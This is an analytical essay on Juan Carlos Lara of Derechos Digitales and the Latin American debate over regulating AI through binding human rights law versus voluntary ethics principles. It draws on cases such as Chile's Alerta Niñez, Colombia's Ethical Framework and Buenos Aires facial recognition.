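# Juan Carlos Lara on binding human rights law and voluntary ethics principles for AI

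## Juan Carlos Lara, Derechos Digitales and the dispute over AI rules

Juan Carlos Lara, who signs his work as J. Carlos Lara, is a Chilean lawyer and one of the two executive directors of Derechos Digitales, a non-profit that works on human rights and digital technology across Latin America. He thinks states should govern artificial intelligence through enforceable law that starts from human rights and due process. In his view, ethics codes and rules that companies write for themselves cannot replace such law. His opponents think principles and lighter rules suit a fast-changing technology better, at least for now. The dispute bears on AI bills that Chile and several of its neighbours have taken up.

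Lara studied law at the University of Chile and took a master's degree at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the team page in Derechos Digitales' *20 years defending digital rights in Latin America*. He was a research assistant at the University of Chile's Centre of Studies in Information Law and has worked as an intellectual property consultant for public and private clients. Necessary and Proportionate's *J. Carlos Lara*, a biography from when he managed public policy and research at Derechos Digitales, lists both jobs without dates. He held that post by 2016, when re:publica's conference speaker page, *J. Carlos Lara*, listed him as Research & Policy Manager.

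Lara became co-executive director on 1 September 2021, together with Jamila Venturini, a Brazilian journalist and researcher. Derechos Digitales announced in *The Start of a New Cycle* that the pair would succeed María Paz Canales after her four years in charge. The year 2021 is inferred from those four years and a World Economic Forum profile, *María Paz Canales Loebel*, which dates her directorship from 2017. Lara and Venturini still share the job. On 26 October 2026 Derechos Digitales reported that Lara had spoken that month, as co-executive director, to legislators from across the Americas about police and security uses of AI. Three days later Derechos Digitales (2026) gave Venturini the same title in its programme for a regional internet governance forum in Brazil.

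### How Derechos Digitales came to AI

Canales helped found the organisation in 2005. It first focused on internet access and free licences for creative work, and it helped translate and adapt the Creative Commons licences for Chile. In a joint interview with the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), Venturini and Lara say that a handful of companies later came to control the popular services, and governments began to put the same technologies to questionable uses. The organisation now publishes research and a weekly column, gives grants to other groups, and lobbies. Wahnish (2026) records in *Anual Report 2025* that in 2025 the organisation's staff took part in the Chilean Chamber of Deputies' proceedings on deepfakes and challenged a new intelligence law before Ecuador's Constitutional Court.

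An early statement of Derechos Digitales' position on AI came from Canales, not Lara, in March 2020. *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About AI?* (Canales, 2020) discussed systems that Latin American governments were already using or preparing to use. Chile had Alerta Niñez in child welfare, Argentina had Prometea in the courts, and Colombian prosecutors had Prisma, which predicts whether an accused person will reoffend. Canales admitted that much of what governments called AI was fairly modest automation. She worried about the people subject to these systems, who were mostly in vulnerable situations, had no real chance to refuse, and often had no way to appeal a decision or claim reparation for it. She called ethics a starting point that could not meet the requirements of constitutions and international human rights law.

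She thought data protection law did not close the gap either. Bolivia and Ecuador had no such law at the time, and Chile's authority could not properly supervise private companies. Even a good data protection law deals mainly with individuals, while an automated system can disadvantage a whole group. She proposed that anyone who builds, buys or finances such a system, including development banks, should assess its effect on people's rights. She also complained about who was writing the national AI strategies. Chile's science ministry had picked ten experts, and a Mexican survey meant to "democratize" the debate drew 1,585 participants, 3% of them from the social sector.

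Derechos Digitales then carried out case studies, which Venturini describes in a set of statements that the US-based Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) collected from Latin American groups. She dates the organisation's analysis of AI and human rights from 2021, though Canales's chapter shows that the interest is older. By the time of her statement, the researchers had finished six studies of government systems and were about to publish four more. They used a test from human rights law, which asks whether a law authorises the system (legality), whether something less intrusive could do the job (necessity), and whether the gain is worth the burden on people's rights (proportionality). They found repeated failures. For example, public bodies sometimes did not comply with the rules on access to information, which also hindered the research.

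Ten studies by an advocacy group cannot show how common such failures are. The studies are also about governments, so they are better evidence for the need to constrain the state than for the claim that private companies ignore their own ethics codes.

### The kinds of rules in dispute

Voluntary ethics principles are statements of values for AI, such as fairness or transparency, that no court or regulator can enforce. A company that breaks one may harm its reputation, but the principle itself gives nobody grounds to sue. Canales cites a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena that counted more than 80 sets of AI principles, guides and technical standards worldwide. The same few words recurred (transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility, privacy), but the drafters did not agree on what they meant.

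Self-regulation goes a step further, with companies writing rules, applying them and policing themselves. The example closest to Lara's own work is Meta's Oversight Board, a panel the company created to review its decisions about posts, because Derechos Digitales uses it. In their letter in the annual report by Wahnish, Lara and Venturini count two of the Board's decisions among the successes of 2025. One reversed the censorship of a political poem critical of Argentina's government, and the other ordered the removal of a post that incited violence against an activist in Peru. Self-regulation can therefore get results for people, but Meta decided the Board's remit, and no legislature voted for the Board.

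States and international bodies adopt soft law knowing that it does not bind them. One example is the Global Digital Compact, which United Nations member states adopted in 2024. Lara and Venturini complain in the same letter that its implementation "still lacks binding mechanisms for states". The best-known soft-law texts on AI, from UNESCO and the OECD, are part of the argument for lighter rules.

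Binding law creates legal duties that a court or public authority can enforce. Lara discusses one example, Chile's Law 20.453 of 2010, in his chapter of the organisation's anniversary report, *Latin America in a Glimpse*, by Venturini, Lara and colleagues. The law made Chile the first country to legislate for net neutrality. It forbids internet providers from blocking, degrading or arbitrarily discriminating against content, and requires them to be open about their service plans. Lara credits organised citizens with getting it passed and takes it as proof that law can protect equality online. It is a fairly easy example, though, because it covers a known set of telecom providers and one kind of conduct, whereas an AI law may have to cover anyone from a hospital to a phone maker.

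Due process is a person's right to know the reasons for a decision, contest it and have an impartial authority review it. Two statements in the EFF collection describe systems that lack it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Brazil paid a cash benefit called Emergency Aid and used automated checks to decide who qualified. Clarice Tavares of InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, reports that some people were denied the benefit because of inconsistencies in the registration databases, with no human decision and no administrative procedure for challenging the refusal. Colombia uses a system called SISBEN to classify households for social programmes. Juan Diego Castañeda of Fundación Karisma, a digital rights group, says that beneficiaries cannot find out how the system classifies them and have no procedure for being heard.

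The Brazilian case also illustrates the difference between two ways of writing binding law. Risk-based regulation sorts AI systems by likely harm and puts heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. The European Union's AI Act is the usual model. *El derecho a la imagen y otros derechos humanos* lists the Act's four risk categories as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act bans systems in the top category, such as those for social scoring, and requires traceable data, transparency and human oversight for high-risk ones. Such a law would classify the benefits system before anyone applied, and the operator would have to meet the duties for its category.

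Rights-based regulation starts from people's existing human rights and gives them a remedy when someone violates those rights. The applicant whom the system turned down could demand reasons, appeal, and get the money if the refusal was wrong, whatever the system's risk category. But she has to know that something went wrong and have the time and money to pursue it. Risk-based duties apply even if nobody complains, but an operator can fulfil all of them and still not give her an answer. A legislature can combine the two approaches. The AI Act itself lets people complain to a regulator and, for certain high-risk systems, ask for an explanation. The most important test of a bill is whether it gives people a remedy.

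### Whom human rights treaties bind

A human rights treaty binds the states that ratify it. The central one in Latin America is the American Convention on Human Rights. Its first two articles require governments to respect the rights in the Convention, ensure that people can exercise them, and pass any domestic laws needed to do so. Priscilla Ruiz Guillén of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 stresses these articles in the EFF collection. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights hears cases against states, but nobody can bring a case against a company there.

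The treaty applies to companies indirectly. In *Velásquez Rodríguez*, a 1988 judgment about a forced disappearance in Honduras, the Court held that a state can be responsible for a private person's abuse if it did not take due care to prevent or respond to it. So a government that leaves companies free to violate people's rights may itself be in breach. It can avoid this by passing legislation, which companies then have to obey as national law. Some countries, including Chile, also allow constitutional actions directly against private parties, but these too are based on national law.

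A case from Buenos Aires shows how much this can achieve. The city had installed facial recognition in public places to find fugitives. The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, a lawyers' organisation, brought an *amparo*, a fast court action to protect constitutional rights, and the court ordered the city to disconnect the system. Tomás Pomar, writing for the observatory in the EFF collection, says the system's lack of transparency was a key reason for the order. His account mentions no special AI statute. Pomar adds that the manufacturer still refuses to disclose the datasets and other parts of the system it supplied.

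The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies in that position. They include the existing duty of states to protect people against abuse by companies, and the need for victims to have access to a remedy. Their main addition is that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, even where the local government does not meet its own duties. The drafters deliberately used the word "responsibility" for companies and "duty" for states. To meet this responsibility, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding out what harm its business does or might do to people, acting on the findings, checking whether the action worked, and reporting on all of this. If the company has caused or contributed to harm, it should help to put that harm right.

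A facial recognition supplier that followed the Principles would have examined how its product affects passers-by before selling it to a city. No court can require this under the Principles alone, because they are soft law. But a legislature can make due diligence a legal duty, as France did for its largest companies in 2017. Canales reports that Derechos Digitales has also been involved in B-Tech, a UN human rights office project that applies the Principles to technology companies.

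### Which texts are Lara's

Much of what Derechos Digitales publishes on AI agrees with Lara's position, which makes it easy to credit him with more than he wrote. He is the named author of the chapter on connectivity in Venturini and colleagues and the chapter on free expression and disinformation in *Derechos digitales en Iberoamérica* (Ávila, Costa and colleagues, 2023). Neither is mainly about AI, and other people wrote the 2023 book's chapter on AI ethics. He and Venturini both signed the letter in the annual report, and they gave the interview to APC together, with no indication of who said what. He was general editor of Derechos Digitales' *Internet en México* (2016), a book on human rights online that Google helped to fund, so he supervised the text but did not write all of it. The organisation as a whole is responsible for its submissions to the United Nations, such as APC and Derechos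 Digitales' *Contribución conjunta sobre derechos humanos en el entorno digital en Chile*, and for the paper on AI surveillance by Derechos Digitales (2025), which lists Lucía Camacho and Paloma Lara-Castro as contacts. Individuals sign the organisation's columns, as Nicole Solano Chavarría did with *Ni destructora ni salvadora, lo que hay en medio del mito* in October 2026. Lara-Castro, a lawyer from Paraguay who directs the organisation's public policy work, is a different person from Lara.

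## Lara's case for binding human rights law

Lara's case for binding law comes from texts about online speech and large platforms as well as AI. Some steps of the argument about AI are therefore inferences from what he has said about the other two subjects.

### Free expression and the power of the state

Lara's chapter in Ávila and colleagues, published in March 2023, covers free expression, cybersecurity, disinformation and net neutrality. In the book's prologue, Trinidad Jiménez and José Antonio Sanahuja summarise his argument about expression. The spread of internet access gave far more people the means to speak in public, but it also brought more unlawful or socially harmful speech. Lara accepts that this needs a response, but he stresses that free expression in Latin America was often repressed before the internet, and that this repression could spread or get worse online.

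Some harmful speech is lawful. Using a fake video to trick someone out of their savings is already a crime in most countries, but a misleading article about a candidate may do harm without breaking any law. If a government can punish whatever it considers harmful, it can punish its critics. Article 13 of the American Convention limits this power by forbidding prior censorship, with a narrow exception, and by allowing later penalties only if a law expressly sets them out and they are necessary for certain aims, such as protecting other people's reputations.

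Only part of this applies to AI. With speech, people mostly need the state not to interfere. But when a computer program rejects someone's application for benefits, that person needs the state to act, either by explaining its own decision or by making a company explain one. So a lawyer who worries about both situations will want heavy duties on whoever runs the system and tight limits on how officials use their powers, which are hard to achieve in the same statute.

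Two other contributors to the book would add to a rights-based approach. María Mercedes Serrano Pérez, who writes about data protection, thinks the law has to protect people from the threats of new technology, but she also wants ethics to play a part in assessing that technology. Renata Ávila thinks new rules should also cover competition and consumer protection. This matters for Lara's argument because a company's size can be a problem even when nobody can point to a violated right.

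### The Rio workshop and the APC interview

In August 2024, academics and activists met for three days at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro to discuss AI, human rights and social justice. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, and Social Justice* (Mendes, 2024) reports their discussions, and Lara and Venturini supervised the text. It presents the group's views, so a given claim in it may not be Lara's own.

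The participants criticized companies more harshly than the prologue's summary of the 2023 chapter did. According to Mendes's introduction, technology companies profit from violating people's rights by extracting and trading data about every part of their lives and feeding it to AI systems without notice, while states do nothing or have fallen under the companies' influence.

In the report's prologue, Nicolás Grossman and Gloria Guerrero present the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries and jurisdictions and sorts its evidence into 19 areas. In its first edition, most countries had no legal framework to protect fundamental rights where AI is in use, and those that had one often lacked the means to enforce it. International cooperation was the highest-scoring area. So governments were better at making commitments to each other than at protecting people at home, which is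 roughly what a sceptic about soft law would expect. Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO told the workshop that international bodies had found it very hard to monitor how countries put AI systems into practice.

The index is limited as evidence because it tracks commitments and legal frameworks rather than harm to people, and because it helped to fund the workshop report. Its finding about enforcement also poses a problem for both sides, since a binding law that nobody enforces may do no more for people than an ethics code.

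The report's foreword, by Fernanda Bruno, Venturini and Paola Ricaurte, also considers the resources and labour behind AI. AI systems need minerals, energy, water and large numbers of workers to sort data. Many of these workers are women and migrants in very insecure jobs, and some of the minerals lie in nature reserves or on land sacred to indigenous peoples. Due process in automated decisions does little to protect the rights of these workers and communities, because such decisions aren't the source of the harm to them. The workers need labour law, and the communities near the mines need environmental law and a say over their land.

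Lara made a more direct demand for legislation in a joint interview with Venturini, which APC published on 22 April 2025. The interviewer, Leila Nachawati, asked what role Big Tech companies play in the rise of authoritarianism and how to counter it. Lara and Venturini said it would be easy to blame the companies for authoritarianism, but naive to ignore their part in it. They accused the companies of amplifying ideologies through opaque algorithms and business models that favour polarisation, and of often siding with authoritarian leaders. They called for laws that make the companies put human rights and democracy "above commercial interests" and answer to their users instead of their shareholders. They did not compare laws with ethics codes for AI.

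They returned to enforceability in their letter in the organisation's annual report for 2025, complaining that the Global Digital Compact does not bind states. The emphasis moves from repressive states in 2023, to companies in 2025, to states that avoid firm commitments. That may reflect the occasions more than any change of mind, since the first text was a chapter on free expression and the second answered a question about Big Tech.

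### The steps of the argument

Applied to AI, Lara's argument has four steps:

1. **AI systems affect rights that people already have.** Lara and Venturini say in the interview that technology is not neutral and can improve lives or infringe rights. Applying this to AI is a small inference.
2. **Ethics codes do not settle who owes what to whom, and they provide no penalty or remedy.** This is an inference from the complaint about the Compact. Canales, his predecessor, made a similar point about AI ethics in 2020.
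3. **Companies have commercial reasons to prefer such codes.** Lara and Venturini say that the companies' business models conflict with people's rights. That companies favour voluntary codes for this reason is an inference.
4. **States must therefore legislate, supervise and provide redress.** The two call for legislation and for companies to be accountable to users. Supervision by a public authority and redress for victims are inferences, though both fit the demand for accountability.

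The claim about existing rights is well supported. Mantilla and Camacho (2026), Lara's colleagues at Derechos Digitales, list health, justice, education, employment, child protection, welfare and public security among the sectors where AI systems play a part in decisions. Derechos Digitales' *The challenge of building the future of human rights* (2025) adds that private actors usually drive the change, without transparency or democratic oversight. Patients and defendants had rights before these systems existed, and do not lose them because a hospital or court buys software. An advantage of Lara's approach is that a legislature can say a defendant is entitled to reasons without first deciding what AI is.

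Lara and Venturini treat non-binding instruments as useful even though they lack an enforceable remedy. In the interview with APC, they count their proposals for the Global Digital Compact among the valuable results of working with the association. They also mention joint reports on Chile, Brazil and Ecuador for the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine each other's human rights records. The review's recommendations are not enforceable in court either. Derechos Digitales uses soft law to put pressure on governments. The disagreement with supporters of voluntary principles is about whether AI also needs binding rules.

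The claim about companies' motives is the weakest of the four. A company can profit from a code and still follow it. It may also prefer a law, if the law suits it or burdens smaller competitors more. Nicole Solano Chavarría, a colleague of Lara's, makes a point close to the second in her October 2026 column for Derechos Digitales. She writes that AI companies used to promise that their technology would save humanity and now warn that it could destroy it. She thinks both stories present AI as an inevitable force with a will of its own, and that this helps the companies inflate investors' expectations, escape responsibility and shape regulation around the world. If she is right, the companies are trying to influence binding law as well as avoid it, and they can still influence a legislature that decides to regulate.

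Solano Chavarría wants people to ask who makes the decisions about AI and whose interests those decisions serve. This is the right question for a lawyer, because a court can only give orders to a person or an organisation. But her column is a less convincing reason to set aside warnings about future disasters. A warning can be useful to a company and also true, and people can be responsible for a system that does things they never intended. A law could require companies to prevent such disasters and also give a remedy to people whom AI systems have already harmed.

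### A risk score for children in Chile

Chile's Alerta Niñez ("child alert") shows how the argument applies to a family. The system uses government records to estimate the risk that a child will suffer abuse, neglect or another violation of their rights, and local child welfare offices use the results to decide which families to contact first. Matías Valderrama examined it in a 2021 case study for Derechos Digitales. The aim is good, and the list could bring help to a child sooner. Derechos Digitales (2019) said governments in the region were enthusiastic about such systems because they believed the systems would solve social problems faster or better.

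Suppose an official visits a mother because her son has a high score, and the score depends partly on an old neglect report about someone else. The ministry in charge has signed an ethics code that promises fairness and transparency. The code might have prevented the mistake if it had led the developers to check their data for errors. The ministry could also make the code binding between itself and the developers by writing it into their contract, but the mother is not a party to that contract. If she complains that the ministry has broken its promise, the ministry can ignore her.

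With due process, she could find out why the official came, including which records raised the score. She could show that the report is about another person. A judge or another authority independent of the programme would then decide who is right, and could order the ministry to correct the record and withdraw the score.

Chilean law already provides some of this. Law 19.880, the administrative procedure law of 2003, requires public bodies to give reasons for decisions that affect people's rights and lets people appeal, but it generally does not allow separate appeals against preparatory steps. A ministry could say that a score is only a preparatory step, since officials use it to decide whom to visit and the score does not itself take anything away from the family. New legislation could give families a right to see and contest the score itself. It would also have to make the ministry tell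 families that they have a score, because the mother in the example only found out when somebody knocked on her door.

The case is harder if all the records are correct. The score then means that children with similar records have more often come to harm, and the mother cannot disprove this by showing that she is a good parent. She would have to argue that the model works badly for families like hers, which takes expert help and data that she does not have. Poorer families also use more public programmes, so government databases hold more records about them, which can make them look riskier than a rich family with the same problems. One family's appeal is unlikely to expose this, but an independent audit of the whole system, which a law can require, has a better chance.

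Appeals by parents also don't help a child whom the system wrongly ranks as safe, because nobody in that family has a reason to appeal. If a child is in immediate danger, the office has to act first and leave the review until afterwards. A good law on such systems would therefore need accuracy checks and rules for emergencies as well as a right of appeal.

### When the law itself is the danger

Binding law can also make it easier for a state to violate people's rights. Derechos Digitales knows this from its own history, because it began by opposing the expansion of intellectual property law, which is binding. In May 2005, according to its anniversary column, its then director Daniel Álvarez Valenzuela called intellectual property a "gag" on free expression.

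Surveillance is the more serious case today. *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*, by Al Sur, a group of Latin American digital rights organisations, explains why facial recognition appeals to the authorities. The technology is less accurate than fingerprints or iris scans, but it needs no physical contact, so the authorities can use it to watch public places on a large scale. A legislature can expressly permit the police to do this. Buenos Aires did so in 2020, when it wrote its facial recognition system into its public security law. A court later ordered it to disconnect the system.

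Lara recognises the danger, which is the main reservation in his 2023 chapter, as Jiménez and Sanahuja summarise it. In the interview with APC, he and Venturini object to governments' use of technology for "questionable purposes". They also warn that opponents of human rights are taking over the language of freedom. His position suggests a reply, though this too is an inference: a law must respect human rights as well as be binding. A statute that authorises facial recognition meets the requirement of legality, but the state must still show that the system is necessary and proportionate. In Argentina, the main human rights treaties have had constitutional rank since 1994, so a judge there can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with them.

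This is a good reply where judges are independent. Elsewhere, people can turn to the Inter-American system, but normally only after trying the national courts, and it is slow. Manfredo Velásquez was abducted in 1981, and the Inter-American Court ruled on his disappearance in *Velásquez Rodríguez* seven years later. An ethics code would be no better, since a government that ignores its own judges is unlikely to obey a list of principles. But the lack of a statute can sometimes protect people. If no law authorises a surveillance system, its opponents can challenge it on that ground alone, and a bad law would remove that argument. In a country with weak courts, stopping such a law may do more for human rights than passing a general law on AI.

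## The case for voluntary principles and lighter rules

Some of Lara's opponents think voluntary principles are mostly enough to govern AI, at least while it is changing quickly. Others accept that AI needs binding law but want only a little, aimed at particular uses. An objection to one position may not apply to the other. If people ignore principles that carry no penalty, that weakens the case for ethics codes but not for a short law that imposes fines.

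### What the OECD and UNESCO ask for

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Under these principles, people who develop or operate AI systems should respect human rights and the rule of law, explain how their systems work, keep them safe, and take responsibility for the results. Anyone harmed by a system should get enough information to challenge its output. Governments should pay for research, train workers and write policies that help trustworthy AI spread. *The Colombian case*, by Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio, reports that 42 countries had signed up by 2021, including Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru.

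The 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. Most of its provisions are for governments. Under it, they should assess the likely effects of AI systems on people, protect personal data, make sure a human is always responsible, and prevent the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Companies should check whether their systems harm human rights and account for what they do about it.

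Despite its title, the Recommendation draws heavily on human rights. The first value it lists is respect for human rights and human dignity. Its proportionality principle requires an AI method to suit a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary to achieve it, which is close to the test that Derechos Digitales used in its case studies. The Recommendation also calls on states to investigate harm from AI systems and to set up strong enforcement so that victims get redress. A government that followed it closely would pass some of the binding law that Lara wants, but individuals have no way to enforce the Recommendation itself.

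Agustina Del Campo, of CELE, a free-expression research centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, warns that developing ethical and legal principles together can dilute obligations that international law already imposes. A government might, for example, start to treat a fair hearing as one good aim among many, not as a legal obligation. Her article, *Tecnologías emergentes y derechos humanos bajo la perspectiva del marco jurídico interamericano* (2025), draws on essays from a Ford Foundation project.

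### Speed, agreement and room to revise

Muñoz and colleagues give three reasons to prefer soft law. Officials can adopt it through a simpler procedure, they can change it as the technology changes, and organisations are less afraid to try AI when they don't face sanctions. They also favour writing the rules together with companies, which usually know more about AI than officials do. This also helps companies avoid spending money on products that a later law would forbid. Isaac Alcalá of Mexico's competition commission called for government, universities and industry to work together on training for self-regulation, according to Vocero.

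The European Union's experience supports the point about speed. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025) traces the AI Act to a process that began in 2015. The first draft, from 2021, did not account for generative AI, so legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. The OECD revised its Principles in 2024 without needing a parliamentary vote.

Soft law also makes it easier for countries to agree. Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues (2025), in *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam*, list three regional declarations on AI from 2023 and 2024, signed in Santiago, Cartagena and Montevideo. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which binds the states that ratify it, had no Latin American signatory until Uruguay signed in September 2025. But countries sign declarations readily in part because signing commits them to so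 little, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of what governments then do.

A better argument is that soft law helps countries develop binding law. Chile's government drew on UNESCO and OECD principles for its 2024 AI bill, Radio Nuevo Mundo reported in *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley para regular* (2024). Peru, however, passed its law first and left its ethics guidelines for later, according to Gutiérrez and Hurtado's *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (2026), a report for Colombia's University of the Andes and the German Konrad Adenauer Foundation.

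Lara addressed ethical frameworks for AI directly in a 2020 paper for CETyS, a technology research centre at the University of San Andrés in Argentina. Muñoz and colleagues cite it for two points, that principles stay theoretical without practical tools and ways to hold people accountable, and that breaking them brings no sanction. The second point is close to the objection that Lara and Venturini later made to the Global Digital Compact.

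Del Campo considers a longer test of the voluntary approach, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which companies have followed to varying degrees since 2011. She writes that several states and international bodies began to push for direct regulation because compliance was voluntary and nobody monitored it effectively. This push is evidence that governments lost patience, but it does not show how many companies changed their behaviour in the meantime.

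### Colombia's Ethical Framework

Colombia went further than most countries in trying to make voluntary principles practical. Armando Guio wrote the Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence for Colombia's Presidency, which published a version in 2020. The government discussed a draft with companies, universities, NGOs and international organisations. At the session for companies, regulators heard which of the proposed tools might get in the way of innovation.

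Most of what is known about the Framework comes from Muñoz and colleagues, who are well placed to explain how it should work but are hardly neutral judges of its success. Guio is one of the three authors, and CETyS paid for the research. Muñoz had also co-written a progress report on digital transformation that the Presidency published.

The Framework has nine principles: transparency and explanation, privacy, human control, security, responsibility, non-discrimination, inclusion, priority for children's rights, and social benefit. It also has eight tools. Public bodies should assess their algorithms, clean their data of errors and prejudice, explain results clearly, check that a project is legitimate, manage ethical risks, adopt internal codes of conduct, and assess effects on privacy. The eighth tool is a public register of algorithms, modelled on those of Amsterdam and Helsinki.

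A public body that uses AI should enter each project in the register, with a short description, the ethical risks, the steps it is taking to address them and prevent discrimination, and contact details. Anyone can then submit questions or complaints. Muñoz and colleagues expect this to create a "positive 'competition'" between public bodies that care about their reputation, without the need for sanctions.

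This could work for a body that wants public approval and knows what is wrong with its system. But each body writes its own entry, and a body that has never noticed its system discriminates will report no problem. Reputation also matters less to an office that hands out welfare benefits than to a company with competitors, because applicants cannot take their claim elsewhere. Castañeda's account of SISBEN is discouraging, since households do not get the explanation that the Framework's first principle promises.

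Muñoz and colleagues give no figures for how many bodies filled in the register, changed a system because of it, or answered a citizen's question. They concede that most AI principles in Latin America, including some of Colombia's, have no method for acting on them attached. They also think the government should take "sturdier action" when it regulates AI. The Framework covers only the public sector, so even good results would not show that companies obey their own codes.

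They cite one discouraging experiment, published in 2018 by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, on whether a code of ethics influences software developers. Students and professional developers decided what to do in a series of workplace ethical dilemmas. Those told to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code made much the same choices as the others. Still, reading a code before a questionnaire is a much weaker prompt than having to publish your risks under your own name, and nobody has tested the register in this way.

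### Rules for uses instead of a law for AI

The best argument for lighter law comes from a paper by Amunátegui and colleagues, two legal scholars and a mathematician at the Catholic University of Chile, published by the university's public policy centre. They discuss Chile's AI bill as it stood in December 2025, before José Antonio Kast's government took office. They argue that the danger of AI depends on how it is used, and compare a general AI law to a "framework law" for electricity or mathematics. A customer service chatbot raises questions of consumer law, while one that helps a surgeon raises questions of medical liability. They add that health, banking and transport already have regulators, and that a general law would create extra costs and disputes about who is in charge. They would instead amend each sector's law where it has gaps.

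They complain that the bill's principles have no practical content and would not help a court to decide a case. They want quite demanding rules for the public sector. An agency would need an audit report showing that an AI system meets technical standards before spending money on it. People would have a right to intelligible reasons for what a public AI system predicts or recommends about them. In the Alerta Niñez example, these rules would give the mother much of what she needs, though she would still need someone independent to hear her appeal.

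They are further from Lara on private companies. They would normally make the injured person prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult when the company holds all the records. They allow a sector's rules to presume fault in exceptional cases.

Del Campo also sees advantages in rules for specific uses, because legislators can define protections more carefully, but she thinks general and specific rules complement each other. She criticises risk-based regulation on human rights grounds because it leaves companies to identify and reduce poorly defined risks, and gives both them and the supervising authority wide discretion. In *Gobernanza global de la IA*, her CELE colleagues González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios (2025) find that such frameworks usually mention human rights but treat them as secondary. Doubts about copying the EU therefore come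 from rights advocates as well as business.

### Local developers and weak regulators

According to the innovation argument, early rules harm local developers most. A multinational can afford a compliance department, but a start-up has to take the money from its product. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues, who work for Niubox, a firm that advises on regulation, warn that strict rules can widen this gap, and they fear delays in fields where AI could help soon, such as farming and health. Amunátegui and colleagues report that Amazon found the Chilean bill's definitions of unacceptable and high risk too broad, and that ALAI, a trade association for internet companies, predicted heavy paperwork and legal uncertainty. Both have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but Chile's Transparency Council, a public body without that interest, also warned against regulating too much or too early.

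Lara has not answered this point about small firms. The laws that he and Venturini called for in 2025 were aimed at Big Tech. Franco Giandana Gigena of Access Now, an international digital rights group, comes closer to an answer in *Regulatory Mapping on Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2024), which calls for rules centred on human rights that also encourage technical skills. Law firms did research for the report without charge, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported it.

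Rules can also help developers find customers. *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), a presentation on the website of the Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS), lists the need for rules that foster "innovation with trust" among the reasons to regulate. A hospital may be more willing to buy from an unknown local firm if the law has made that firm test its product. Neither side has measured how many Latin American start-ups a law would deter or help.

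The capacity argument has better evidence. The EU built its AI Act on years of experience with data protection and cybersecurity. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, Chile has a small industry and fewer resources, and its bill would give the new data protection agency broad powers without a clear increase in its budget. Even the EU needed more time, and in July 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

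Rights advocates accept part of this. Giandana Gigena thinks many countries in the region need to improve their data protection law before they turn to AI. The Rio workshop report by Mendes, which Canada's International Development Research Centre supported, also notes weak enforcement of existing laws. But a state too weak to supervise companies under a law is also too weak to check whether they keep voluntary promises. The Buenos Aires facial recognition case also showed that some rights do not need a new regulator if someone can go to court.

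### Legislating out of fear

In early 2024, the Mexican senator Alejandra Lagunes said in Context's *Latin America joins global AI regulations race as threats grow* that "regulating based on fear can halt innovation." Context belongs to the Thomson Reuters Foundation and had support from Omidyar for its coverage. Lagunes led an AI alliance that Mexico's Congress had set up, and she wanted Mexicans to develop AI instead of only consuming it. She was not against rules, and her alliance was doing preparatory work for regulation. She also worried that AI-generated disinformation would distort that year's presidential election.

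Fernández de Córdova and colleagues call the region's attitude "tecnopánico" and try to measure it by classifying 193 legislative initiatives introduced in 13 countries between January 2021 and mid-September 2025. They found that 114 (59%) mainly impose duties, restrictions or controls, 51 (26%) mainly promote AI, and 28 combine the two. The most common type, with 40 initiatives, creates crimes or increases penalties, often for conduct that is already illegal, such as fraud or identity theft. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues prefer El Salvador's law, which mostly promotes AI.

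These numbers show that legislators like to impose duties, but not why. Most food safety rules also impose duties, and few people would attribute them to panic. A bill against sexual deepfakes may respond to harm that people in the legislator's district have already suffered. The criticism of criminal law is more persuasive, and Lara has reasons to share it. A longer prison sentence for crimes committed with AI doesn't help a person find out why a computer refused her benefits, and a vague new offence could threaten the free expression that he defended in 2023.

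Giandana Gigena replies that people exaggerate both the dangers and the benefits of AI. Some predict the end of humanity, while others expect AI to solve social problems without results to support that hope. He wants evidence and social need to guide legislators, within the limits of human rights. For Mexico, *Hacia una política soberana de inteligencia artificial centrada en derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024) proposes a policy that would both prevent harm and spread the benefits of AI. Lagunes could agree with much of this.

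### Where the two sides disagree

Lara and supporters of Colombia's approach disagree about whether codes change conduct without sanctions. The supporters rely on reputation and public scrutiny, while Lara wants enforceable duties. Colombia could help settle this by publishing what each public body changed after it entered a system in the register. Until someone gathers that evidence, the case for codes rests mainly on how they are supposed to work.

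People also disagree about whether regulators can enforce the laws that legislatures pass, and what to do if they can't. Amunátegui and colleagues would write fewer rules and leave enforcement to authorities that already know their sector. Someone who shares Lara's view would rather give the authority more money and let people go to court themselves. Which approach works better depends a lot on the country, since a sector regulator is only useful where it is competent and independent of the companies it supervises.

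The last question is whether existing law is enough. Sebastian Smart notes in a paper for the Harvard Kennedy School that the UN regards existing human rights law as a foundation, while some scholars want new protections against digital surveillance. Del Campo proposes separating the areas where the law is already precise from those where it needs work. Under that approach, a legislature could leave fraud law unchanged, even for fraud committed with a deepfake. It would have more to do on risk scores like those of Alerta Niñez, where a family's right of appeal is in doubt.

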